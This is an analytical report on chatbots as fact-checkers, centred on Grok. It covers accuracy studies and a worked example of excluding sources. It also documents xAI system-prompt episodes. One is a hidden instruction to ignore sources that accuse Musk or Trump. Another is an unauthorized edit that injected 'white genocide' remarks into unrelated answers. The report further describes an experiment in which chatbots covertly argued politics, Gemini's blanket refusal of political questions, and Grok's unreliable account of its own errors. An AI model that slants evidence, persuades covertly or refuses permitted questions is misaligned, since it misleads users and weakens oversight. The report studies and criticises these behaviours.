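Newer versions haven't eliminated these errors. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok missed some manipulated material during that year's war with Iran but in other cases answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers. In September 2026, somebody altered a photograph from Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping. Grok repeatedly called it authentic and defended details such as the utensils in Musk's hand, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the image, and Microsoft's Copilot said it had insufficient evidence. One photograph is not enough to rank the four chatbots, but Gizmodo compared it with a Getty original, so evidence that would have settled the question existed.

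### Missing evidence and bad evidence

A chatbot can get a claim wrong because it found nothing useful or because it relied on false information. A developer who blocks unreliable sites prevents some errors of the second kind but may cause more of the first, because those sites may also contain facts the chatbot needs.

The best accuracy figures come from Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. For two weeks in February 2026, they turned each day's BBC articles, in six languages, into multiple-choice questions, 2,100 in total, and put them to six chatbots with web search. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o-mini 69.0%. When they asked one day's questions without answer options, accuracy fell by 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on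 the model.

These were mostly simple questions about reported facts, such as where peace talks would take place, so the scores don't measure accuracy on disputed claims. They show that Grok can be very accurate when good reporting exists and the question is clear. Grok struggled with the airport video because there was little reporting on the claim and the picture was faked.

Suzgun and colleagues then had three language models classify the 1,497 errors. In 38.8% the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in another 32.7% it had found a relevant source that gave different details. For instance, when asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, chatbots answered 10–12% based on English-language maritime sources, while the BBC Hindi article behind the question gave 7%. Those sources weren't necessarily bad, since they may have counted different people or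 a different year. Blocking them would have produced the right answer only if the search then found a better match. The chatbot had misread a correct source in only 3.3% of errors, and had overridden the retrieved evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs in 8.2%.

In a bad-evidence error, a chatbot finds plenty of material, but the material is wrong. During the June 2025 conflict, a rumor spread that flight-tracking data showed China sending military cargo planes to Iran. Six days after the rumor first appeared, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked 11 leading chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. Perplexity's account on X cited "multiple credible reports". Similarly, one of the Gemini models that Full Fact tested stated that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as proof.

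Chatbots can also draw false conclusions from accurate reports. DFRLab found that Grok said a fake video of collapsing buildings was real, citing accurate coverage of real strikes by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The coverage showed that Iran had hit Israel, but not whether this video was genuine. A list of trusted outlets would not have prevented the error, because these outlets were reliable. Grok needed to check whether their reports supported its claim about the video.

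Losing a single good outlet may do little harm if others carry the same facts. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, every question came from a BBC article. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC but still got nine in ten right, while Grok cited it in 28.5% of its answers. The BBC tells AI crawlers not to access its site, so the difference may reflect which developers comply. Losing search altogether did much more harm, reducing accuracy from 89–97% to 51–61%. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that giving a model preselected evidence can improve its verdicts.

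The wording of a question can also lead a chatbot to answer wrongly even when its sources are good. When Suzgun and colleagues added a subtle falsehood to questions about real events, chatbots' accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The most susceptible chatbot accepted the invented detail 64% of the time. People asking about a disputed claim often build the claim into the question, so the lower scores may be closer to chatbots' accuracy in arguments on X.

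### Declining to answer

A chatbot that lacks evidence can also decline to give a verdict, and Google's once did so far more often than its competitors. In November 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues posed as casually curious users and asked seven chatbot systems about nine conspiracy theories (*Just Asking Questions*, 2025). Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 36 of the questions, mostly political ones, with one of three stock refusals, saying it couldn't help with elections and politics right now and suggesting Google Search. No other system did anything similar. The seven systems gave about 630 answers in all, so Gemini refused roughly four in ten of its questions.

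Grok's "Fun Mode", since removed from the menu, was at the opposite extreme. When asked whether Trump had rigged the 2024 election, it joked that where there was smoke "there could be fire". In both approaches, the chatbot fails to tell the user that a debunked claim is false.

Gemini no longer seems to refuse such a broad range of questions. Gemini 3 Flash and Pro scored above 90% on Suzgun and colleagues' news questions, where a missing answer counted as wrong, so they could not have refused many. The Gemini models in Full Fact's trial answered questions about British politicians and protest marches, sometimes wrongly, and in September 2026 Gemini gave a verdict on the Trump dinner photograph. However, none of these tests repeated the 2024 questions on the current Gemini app, and Google may still restrict a narrower set of election topics.

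Declining to judge a claim is reasonable when the evidence doesn't exist yet. In June 2025, a post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies about it, and Grok consistently said it couldn't verify the claim. Grok could have been more helpful by mentioning that the same user had posted the same story as an April Fool's joke.

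FitzGerald and colleagues argue that bluntly shutting down a question may do nearly as much harm as endorsing a conspiracy theory. They base this partly on the "backfire effect", in which a correction strengthens the belief it targets, though they concede elsewhere that researchers now dispute it. A simpler objection to blanket refusal is that corrections usually work, so a chatbot that withholds one leaves people with the false belief.

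### Whether people believe the verdicts

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes an early experiment in which people judged political headlines after seeing ChatGPT's assessments. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but its assessments did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, while human fact-checks did. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less. According to a later paper, ChatGPT labeled only 15% of true headlines as true, and either called the rest false or hedged.

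Newer chatbots do better. In a preregistered experiment, with the analysis fixed in advance, Renault and colleagues showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in comparable studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when told that a verdict came from Grok, but not when told that it came from Perplexity. Because its name changes how people respond to an identically worded verdict, Grok is a weaker tool for settling arguments across party lines.

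*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) comes closest to testing what happens when a developer picks the sources. The researchers built two chatbots from GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and Mother Jones, and its system prompt told it to reflect left-leaning principles. The other had a right-leaning prompt and could search only outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Both also had to cite one or two fact-checking sources, such as Snopes, where possible. For each of eight political headlines, 705 Americans rated their trust in the headline on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about it, then rated the headline again. In the first experiment, 412 people used both chatbots, and in the second, 293 people chose one.

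Both chatbots usually labeled headlines correctly. The left-leaning one was right about 88–91% of true headlines and 90–91% of false ones, and the right-leaning one was right about 80–86% of true headlines and 85–91% of false ones. The table gives the average change in trust after each kind of verdict.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
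| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called it true. Trust in false headlines was harder to raise, perhaps because people kept some of their own doubts. Calling headlines "unverifiable" lowered trust in false ones in both experiments and in true ones in the first, so a chatbot that declines to judge a true claim can still make people doubt it.

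The chatbot's politics made little difference. People could see which outlets it used, and most recognized its leaning, but they moved toward its verdict anyway. The exception was that, for true headlines that went against a participant's politics, a chatbot that seemed politically distant raised trust less than a moderate one did. These results are somewhat at odds with the partisan reaction to Grok, possibly because Grok's name reminds people of Musk, while the chatbots in He and colleagues' study had no famous owner.

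Nobody in the experiment rated the headlines a second time without talking to a chatbot, so some of the change may come from rating them twice or from participants' sense of what the researchers wanted. Both chatbots could also draw on fact-checkers, so their high accuracy doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed fact-checkers too.

### Slow persuasion and open argument

People in these experiments had agreed to evaluate a claim, but a developer who wanted to change minds quietly would have to do it during conversations about other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 registered voters. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a custom chatbot with web search. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of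 universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. If the policy had been on a ballot, these effects would correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero on the full attitude scale, and the 1-point shift was not distinguishable from zero, with a margin of −1.6 to 3.7 points.

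The main obstacle was exposing people to the argument. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create openings. Adjusting for people who never got the argument raises the estimate to 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so exposure explains only part of the gap. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open argument.

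The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions right after it, while many had heard the covert arguments weeks before. In a side test on social media, Velez and colleagues found that an effect of 0.168 had fallen to 0.101 after three weeks. If the effect of the open argument faded at the same rate, it would still be several times as large as the covert effect.

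A request to check a post falls somewhere between these two conditions. The user raises the subject, so the developer of a slanted chatbot doesn't have to wait for it to come up. But Grok's short replies on X are often no more than about 75 words, which is closer to a covert mention than to a full argument. The covert result is therefore reassuring about propaganda slipped into recipes and travel plans, but much less reassuring about wrong answers to people who asked.

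Participants in the covert persuasion group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. They suggest that an assistant drawing on biased sources could have a larger effect, but they did not test this.

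## What it means to reject a source

A developer rejects a source by deciding to give it less weight, or none, in a chatbot's answers. Suppose a newspaper reports that a senator took a bribe. The developer can respond in four ways. Exclusion by identity means dropping the newspaper because of who publishes it, whatever it reports. A class discount means giving less weight to newspapers in general. Exclusion by conclusion means dropping every source that reports that the senator took a bribe. The developer can also require primary evidence, such as a bank record, before the chatbot repeats the accusation in its own voice.

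Any of these rules could keep the story out of an answer, so a single answer rarely shows which rule the developer used. But the rules treat other stories differently. Exclusion by identity also drops a later story in which the same newspaper clears the senator, but it keeps a story from a rival newspaper that discovers the same bribe. Exclusion by conclusion does the opposite in both cases.

### Ten outlets and one claim

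An invented example shows how much each rule can change a reader's beliefs. Ten outlets investigate a claim, H. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Before reading anything, a reader gives H a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1. Eight outlets then report that H is true, and two deny it.

An outlet reports H 80% of the time if H is true and 20% of the time if H is false. A report is therefore four times as likely if H is true, so it multiplies the odds of H by four, and a denial divides them by four. The two denials cancel two of the eight reports, and the other six reports multiply the odds by 4⁶, or 4,096.

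The table shows what a reader would conclude under different rules by taking the reports at face value.

| What the developer does | Odds for H | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all ten reports | 4,096 to 1 | 99.98% |
| Drops five outlets without looking at what they reported | 4, 64 or 1,024 to 1 | 80%, 98.5% or 99.9% |
| Treats every outlet as right only 60% of the time | About 11 to 1 | 92% |
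| Drops every report of H | 1 to 16 | 6% |

Deleting the reports of H takes the reader from near certainty that H is true to near certainty that it is false, even though the two remaining outlets are as reliable as before and their reports are unchanged. The reader would be misled in the same direction on any other claim, because someone who sees only denials can never become more confident that a claim is true. If all ten outlets had reported H, the reader would have seen no reports and stayed at 50%.

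A reader who knows the deletion rule and knows that ten outlets reported can work out that the eight missing reports all supported H, and so recover the full odds of 4,096 to 1. The reader needs both facts, because someone who knows only the deletion rule can't tell whether eight reports are missing or none. On X, most of Grok's answers don't name a source, and readers usually have neither fact.

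Exclusion by identity does less damage if the developer ignores what outlets report about H when choosing which to exclude. Whichever five outlets it drops, the rest still favor H. But a developer who knows how outlets tend to cover a subject can pick the eight that will report H, and exclusion by identity then has the same effect as exclusion by conclusion.

A class discount can also affect one side more than the other. Suppose the eight outlets reporting H are newspapers, the two denying it are blogs, and the developer lowers the assumed accuracy of only the newspapers, to 60%. The odds for H fall to 1.6 to 1, or about 62%.

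If an outlet reports a claim H equally often whether H is true or false, its report does not change the odds of H, so excluding the outlet loses no information. The best argument for excluding an outlet is therefore a record showing that its reports carry little or no information.

The calculation also assumes that the outlets work independently. If the eight that reported H all rewrote one news agency's story, they count as one report. With two independent denials against it, the odds for H are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Critics who complain that news organizations copy one another therefore have a strong point, because a reader who counted eight copies as eight investigations would be almost certain of something that is probably false. The reader can correct this by tracing the copies to the original and counting it once. Deleting all eight would also discard the original report and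 lower the probability to 6%.

### An instruction to ignore a conclusion

In February 2025, within about a week of Grok 3's release, X users found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat attributed the screenshots to a user known as Wyatt Walls. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reported that the line was among Grok's search instructions.

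The instruction excluded sources for their conclusions, without naming an unreliable outlet or setting a standard of evidence. Grok had to ignore a careful academic count of Musk's false posts but could use an anonymous post praising his accuracy. Read literally, the instruction also ruled out an article that mentioned the accusation to rebut it.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who led its engineering, confirmed that the line was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Babuschkin blamed an unnamed former OpenAI employee who thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin said the employee "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". The Decoder added that the company's review had reportedly missed the change before a larger update. Babuschkin wrote that "Elon was not involved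 at any point", called the line "obviously not in line with our values", and said that xAI had removed it as soon as people pointed it out.

Some people in the industry doubted this account. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked publicly whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review. An employee may have bypassed colleagues, and a later review may also have missed the line, but either would mean xAI had weak control over an instruction affecting every user's searches.

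Babuschkin also presented the episode as evidence that openness works. In a statement quoted in Windows Central's *Elon was not involved at any point* (2025), he wrote that xAI deliberately leaves its system prompts unprotected so that users can see what it asks of Grok. The Decoder objected that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin replied that this was only to stop Grok from including the prompt in answers by accident. Whatever xAI intended, users found the line quickly, but only those who saw the screenshots had reason to allow for the missing sources.

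The instruction did not fully control what Grok said. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a Business Insider report that Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X, even as its displayed reasoning included the instruction to ignore sources that accused him. One likely reason is that a rule about search results doesn't erase what the model learned in training. After xAI removed the line, Nolan's magazine asked Grok the question, and it answered that Musk amplifies disinformation but is "not the top dog".

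The Decoder found that by April 13, Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer named Musk or Trump as the biggest spreader and instead replied that identifying one was difficult. Because the answer stayed the same after rephrasing and follow-up questions, The Decoder suspected that xAI had changed it on purpose. That is plausible, but a broader change to the prompt or the model could have had the same effect.

The April answer may even have been better than the earlier ones. People can check whether Musk has posted particular false claims, but who is the "biggest" spreader depends on whether they count posts, views or harm. The February instruction would have been a bad rule even if the accusation against Musk were false, because it removed the accusing sources whether or not they were right.

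### Media Matters and Rolling Stone

In June 2025, Grok linked @catturd2, an X account run by the conservative commentator Phillip Buchanan, to "right-wing extremism". Buchanan insisted that Grok was lying. Grok defended itself by citing Rolling Stone magazine and Media Matters for America, a progressive group that monitors conservative media. Al-Sibai quotes Musk's response to Grok in *You Are Being Updated This Week*: "Your sourcing is terrible." Musk added that "only a very dumb AI" would believe those two sources, and told Grok that xAI would update it that week.

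Musk objected to who published the reports, so he was calling for exclusion by identity. In the case of Media Matters, this has a sound argument behind it. The group looks for falsehood and extremism on one side of politics, so its criticism of a conservative is weak evidence of how he compares with other commentators. Suppose, for illustration, that a partisan group labels as "extremist" 90% of actual extremists on the other side and 60% of everybody else there. The label then multiplies the odds that someone is an extremist by only 1.5, which raises a probability of 50% to 60%. "Extremism" is also partly a matter of judgment, so a chatbot that repeats a label from someone's political opponents in its own voice gives it more weight than it deserves.

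But a source's politics doesn't by itself make its documents false. In disputes about what somebody said, much of the evidence is recordings and screenshots, and a genuine recording is still genuine if an opponent saved it. Opponents may also find real errors that friends didn't want to look for. In a study by He and colleagues, left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots that could also consult fact-checkers both judged most headlines correctly.

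Grok could therefore use a Media Matters page to find the original posts, check that they were genuine, and describe what Buchanan wrote. It should attribute the word "extremist" to whoever used it. Banning Media Matters outright would exclude the posts it documents as well as the label.

Musk's complaint also put a magazine and a campaigning group in the same category without pointing to an error by either. The Post Millennial's *Elon Musk vows to update Grok after chatbot uses Media Matters* gives the conservative side of the dispute. It describes the reports as smears and says conservatives often accuse both outlets of bias, but it doesn't identify a false statement in the reports. Grok's output had included an offer to clarify if anybody supplied "specific examples of lies". A list of errors would let outsiders judge whether an exclusion was fair.

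The same rule has to apply to groups the developer likes. In July 2025, after xAI instructed Grok to assume that some media information is biased, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, according to Fortune (2025). Anyone who discounts Media Matters as partisan should discount Heritage on that question for the same reason.

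### The dispute over political violence

On June 17, 2025, an X user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly". It added that left-wing violence was rising but often targeted property, and that definitions of violence vary. Musk replied, "Major fail, as this is objectively false. Grok is parroting legacy media."

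The phrase "legacy media" implies that the answer should be discounted because it came from established news organizations as a class. When another user asked Grok whether it agreed with Musk, Grok said it didn't fully agree. Gizmodo's *Elon Says He’s Working to ‘Fix’ Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025) quotes Grok's figures for the period since 2016: 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths, and 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths. Grok credited "the PNAS study and CSIS" and said it relied on academic and think tank data, not media narratives.

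These figures are real, but Grok attached them to the wrong period. They match a Washington Post analysis of data from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The rise of domestic terrorism is fueled mostly by far-right extremists* (2021) carried that analysis, which covered 2015 to January 2021, so Grok's numbers included a year the user hadn't asked about and left out the most recent four years.

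Grok also cited the wrong kind of study. The "PNAS study" is most likely *A comparison of political violence by left-wing, right-wing and Islamist extremists* (Jasko, LaFree and colleagues, 2022), which examined 1,563 people involved in extremism in the United States whose activities became public between 1948 and 2018. It estimated the probability that a person's act was violent at 0.61 for right-wing extremists and 0.33 for left-wing ones. The gap remained after adjustment for characteristics such as age, sex and criminal history. The study is evidence about how often extremists on each side turn to violence, not a count of incidents since 2016.

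Musk was probably right that Grok got the figures through a newspaper. But the Post had counted entries in a think tank's database, and publishing a count in a newspaper doesn't make it wrong. A developer also can't easily keep the research while rejecting the press, because Jasko and colleagues' data came partly from newspaper accounts and CSIS's database relies on public reports.

#### What the counts include

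The best way to test Grok's answer is to look at how researchers count. CSIS defines terrorism as premeditated violence, or the threat of it, by people outside government who seek political goals by creating a broad psychological impact. This definition leaves researchers many decisions. *The Difficulty of Coding Terrorism* (Byman and McCabe, 2025), written by two of the people responsible for the CSIS data, explains that the data generally exclude riots and attacks that damage only property. They do include some arson, mostly against religious institutions, abortion-related targets and political offices, because the history of those issues makes it an implicit threat to kill. They also include premeditated attacks carried out under cover of a riot, such as parts of the assault on the Capitol on January 6, 2021.

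Changing such rules can alter the totals substantially. The 2021 version of the data lists 25 incidents by left-wing extremists in 2020, while the newer version lists eight, according to Just Security's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025). CSIS warns in its *U.S. Terrorism Incidents Dataset* (2026) that it has refined its rules and that its older figures may no longer be replicable.

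Counting only deaths avoids some of these decisions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted only people killed in politically motivated attacks. Four researchers classified the killers independently and agreed 95.7% of the time. Cato's author also removed some cases after critics objected to them, which reduced the total by 20 deaths. Baptist News Global reported that he has since pointed to a Justice Department paper that shows an even wider gap between right and left, and that he says the Trump administration deleted it.

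| Count | Period | Right-wing | Left-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post analysis of CSIS data | 2015 to January 2021 | 267 incidents, 91 deaths | 66 incidents, 19 deaths |
| CSIS, revised data | Ten years to July 2025 | 112 deaths | 13 deaths |
| CSIS, revised data | January 1 to July 4, 2025 | 1 incident | 5 incidents |
| Cato Institute | 1975 to 2025 | 363 deaths | 68 deaths |
| Cato Institute, without the Oklahoma City bombing | 1975 to 2025 | 195 deaths | 68 deaths |
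| Justice Department | Since 1990 | 520 deaths | 78 deaths |

The revised CSIS figures come from *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025), published three months after Musk's post. The report found that left-wing incidents outnumbered right-wing ones in the first half of 2025, for the first time in more than 30 years. Grok's old data could not have shown that change. But the result is based on six incidents, and critics on both sides dispute which incidents should be counted.

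An article in Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that CSIS left out right-wing cases, including a teenager active in neo-Nazi groups online who allegedly killed his mother and stepfather as part of a plot to assassinate Trump. Another database lists 154 terrorist plots and attacks of all kinds in the same six months. One co-author used to work on that database, which is a reason to check the comparison but not to dismiss it.

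The right-leaning Washington Examiner's *Top study exaggerating threat of right-wing extremism draws data from the SPLC* (2026) begins by attacking the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), whose map of hate groups was one of several sources CSIS used. The SPLC was facing federal fraud charges at the time. Those charges would undermine CSIS's count only if the SPLC had supplied false incidents or led CSIS to misclassify real ones, and the article doesn't show that the SPLC did either.

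The Examiner's other objections are stronger because readers can check them. It points out that CSIS excluded the 2020 riots and a series of arson attacks on Tesla cars and dealerships. CSIS classed attacks motivated by the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as "ethnonationalist", although two of the attackers reportedly had socialist or anarchist connections. It also apparently left out a 2021 attack in Waukesha, Wisconsin, in which a man who had called for violence against white people drove into a Christmas parade and killed six people.

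Including such cases would narrow the gap in deaths but not close it. Left-wing deaths would rise from 13 to 22, compared with 112 on the right, if CSIS also counted the Waukesha attack, the killing of two Israeli embassy staff in May 2025, and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk that September.

The number of incidents depends more on definitions. CSIS counts 41 left-wing incidents from 2016 to July 2025, and an average of about 20 right-wing incidents a year from 2016 through 2024, or roughly 180 in total. Adding the 20 or so Tesla attacks and three attacks related to Israel would bring the left-wing total to about 65, still well below the right-wing total. Counting every violent act in the 2020 riots separately might make the left-wing total larger.

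The claim that right-wing attackers have killed more people since 2016 is well supported, and Musk was wrong if he meant to deny it. Whether right-wing violence has also been more frequent depends on whether the count includes riots and property damage. Grok was right to mention definitions, but it should have explained what its figures covered and how old they were.

A reader could reasonably trust "the media" somewhat less because reporters at different organizations often read the same agencies, call the same experts and share political assumptions, so they can make the same mistake together. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses, as with the outlets that copied one story. But even ignoring the media entirely would not have justified Musk's verdict. If every report of a claim is worthless, the reader is left with whatever belief was reasonable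 before reading them. Calling the claim "objectively false" requires evidence against it, and Musk's reply offered none.

### A source's word about itself

A month earlier, Musk had made a better argument. In May 2025, an X account called @amuse posted an article alleging that the financier George Soros, Bill Gates and the Ford Foundation were using their money to "hijack federal grants". Asked to analyze it, Grok replied that the foundations fund nonprofits but that there was no evidence for the allegation. A user then asked which "verified" sources it had used. According to Harrison Dupré's *Why Elon Musk Is Furious and Publicly Raging at His Own AI*, Grok named The Atlantic, the BBC and the foundations' own websites, and mentioned denials by Soros's foundations.

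Musk called this "embarrassing". IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI or Responsible Chatbot?* (2025) reported his promise that Grok 3.5, the next version, would reason better from first principles and be more skeptical about "a source's own data about itself". Harrison Dupré noted that it was unclear whether Musk objected more to the news outlets or to the foundations' statements.

An organization accused of misusing money will usually deny it whether or not it is guilty, so a denial is weak evidence of innocence. The same is true of a news organization's statement that it has high editorial standards. Grok called its sources "credible" and "backed by independent audits and editorial standards", but it didn't say who carried out the audits or what they found.

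An independent audit would be better evidence than a denial, because the auditor can contradict the organization. So Grok should have looked for the audits and grant records behind the websites, which could still support its answer. A denial isn't evidence of guilt just because it is weak evidence of innocence, and the article's author still had to show that somebody had hijacked a grant. According to the author, Grok also supplied one of the article's figures and later called it inaccurate. A demand for primary evidence should have caught that error too.

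Demanding primary evidence can be fairer than the other kinds of rejection because the chatbot can still use a report if the primary document exists and supports it. But the demand becomes exclusion by conclusion if a developer makes it only of unwelcome claims. The demand can also be impossible to meet. The Decoder describes a New York Times test that recreated older versions of Grok from their system prompts. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent, the version from May 16, 2025, replied that it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". Every count of political violence depends on disputed definitions, so a chatbot that requires a neutral count will never answer the question.

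Musk's principle also applies to xAI. Babuschkin's statement that Musk had nothing to do with the February instruction may well be true, but it is a company's account of its own conduct, and xAI would have had a motive to make it either way. A record of who edited the prompt and who approved the edit would be much better evidence.

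## Instructions about sources in the system prompt and in search

xAI's published system prompts are the closest thing outsiders have to such a record. They don't identify who wrote or approved a line, but they give wording and dates, and programmers and reporters have tested what some of the lines do.

*Grok* (Willison, 2025) quotes two sentences about sources from the system prompt of Grok 4, which had been released two days earlier. The first is an instruction to search for "a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders" when a question is controversial. The second is "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased."

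Suppose a user asks whether the left or the right has been more violent. Grok writes its own search queries the way it writes everything else, by continuing the text in front of it. Without the first sentence, it might search for "political violence statistics" and get a think tank's count plus some newspaper articles about it. With that sentence, it is more likely to search for criticism of the count as well. The program then adds the results to the same text, and because of the second sentence, Grok may report a newspaper's conclusion as one side's opinion or leave it out.

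The list of pages Grok encountered will show a change in how it searches, but not a change in how it reads those pages, because the same pages can support a confident answer or a hedged one.

A chatbot may also receive a summary of a web page instead of the page itself. According to an unofficial copy of Grok's instructions from February 2026, the tool for opening a web page sends the page to a second language model with a note from Grok on what to look for, and that model returns a summary. If the note specifies signs of bias, the summary may include those and omit the page's figures.

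Read literally, the sentence about media covers only "subjective viewpoints", and a newspaper's count of deaths isn't one. But a language model might not follow that distinction, so only tests can show how much the instruction also leads it to discount factual reporting.

### An unauthorized edit and a skeptical prompt

In mid-May 2025, Grok's account on X began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The questions covered subjects including baseball, animals and taxes (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). When one user asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate, Grok replied about farm attacks and did not mention baseball.

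On May 15, xAI announced that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said this violated its internal policies and core values, Neowin reported. It was the second such episode in three months, after the February instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. By xAI's description, the May edit dictated the response itself rather than which sources to use, so no choice of sources could have corrected it. The model receives the system prompt whatever the user asks, so a badly worded instruction about South Africa can intrude anywhere, even in replies about baseball.

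xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* called the release "genuinely interesting" and used it to argue for public prompts generally.

The newly public prompt for Grok's X account showed that an earlier step analyzed the post and Grok then turned that analysis into a short reply. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that the prompt described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and included the line "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." The prompt also instructed Grok to treat the analysis as a first-pass internet search and not as its own beliefs. Because the first search was over by then, these lines mostly affected how Grok interpreted the results.

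The line is a problem because it singles out one kind of source. The prompt had no similar warning about posts on X, which are often worse evidence. A general warning against deferring blindly to any source would be harmless.

That same month, Grok told a user that it was skeptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust "without primary evidence". There is abundant primary evidence, including Nazi Germany's own records. The reply resembles the prompt, though nobody has shown that the prompt caused it. Grok attributed the reply to a "programming error", but a model's account of its own behavior is poor evidence of the cause.

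### July 2025

The next big change came on Sunday, July 6, two days after Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. According to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, xAI added several lines at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time. For current events, subjective claims and statistics, xAI instructed Grok to find diverse sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Grok did not need to repeat this assumption to the user. xAI also told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them.

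*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) compared this with the May wording. In May, xAI told Grok not to defer automatically, which left it free to read a report and find it reliable. In July, xAI told Grok what to assume about reliability before it read the report. Lucas Hansen, a programmer who cofounded the nonprofit CivAI, called the new text more aggressive than the old. xAI also allowed Grok to leave the assumption unstated, which made things worse for readers, who might see a newspaper's view discounted without learning why.

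On July 8, Grok's X account praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI briefly took Grok offline and deleted the part of Grok 3's prompt that allowed politically incorrect claims.

The timing suggests that this sentence was to blame, and Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". But Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". In its own review, xAI blamed other text, including the unpublished line that Willison had spotted, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". That line may have done more damage than the published sentence. The published sentence was also in Grok 4's prompt on July 11, and xAI restored it elsewhere on July 15, which would be strange if the company thought it had caused the posts.

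xAI maintained separate prompts for its app and its X account, so the revisions that followed don't form one tidy sequence. On July 11, it asked Grok for more independence and warned it against blind trust in secondary sources, giving the mainstream media as an example. A saved copy of a July 13 revision, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), extends the assumption of bias from the media to X users and asks for empirical evidence instead of anecdotes. This was a real improvement. A prompt that discounts newspapers but not anonymous posts raises the relative weight of the posts, even if its author only meant to make Grok careful.

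### Forty-one questions under old prompts

To test how much such wording matters, The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. The questions came from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, and the Times published its analysis in September 2025.

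By July 11, more than half the answers had moved to the right, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage of the Times article reproduced by FlowingData. The Decoder's summary says only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics and omits this shift.

At least 21 of the 41 answers moved right and about 14 moved left. If 35 answers were each equally likely to move either way, a split at least as lopsided as 21 to 14 would occur about three times in ten, so the totals are weak evidence of a general push to the right. The sorting by subject and the large changes in individual answers are harder to attribute to chance. For example, Grok declined to answer the question about political violence since 2016 under the May prompt, but under the July 6 prompt it answered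 that "data and analysis suggest the left has been associated with more violent incidents", which CSIS's count doesn't support.

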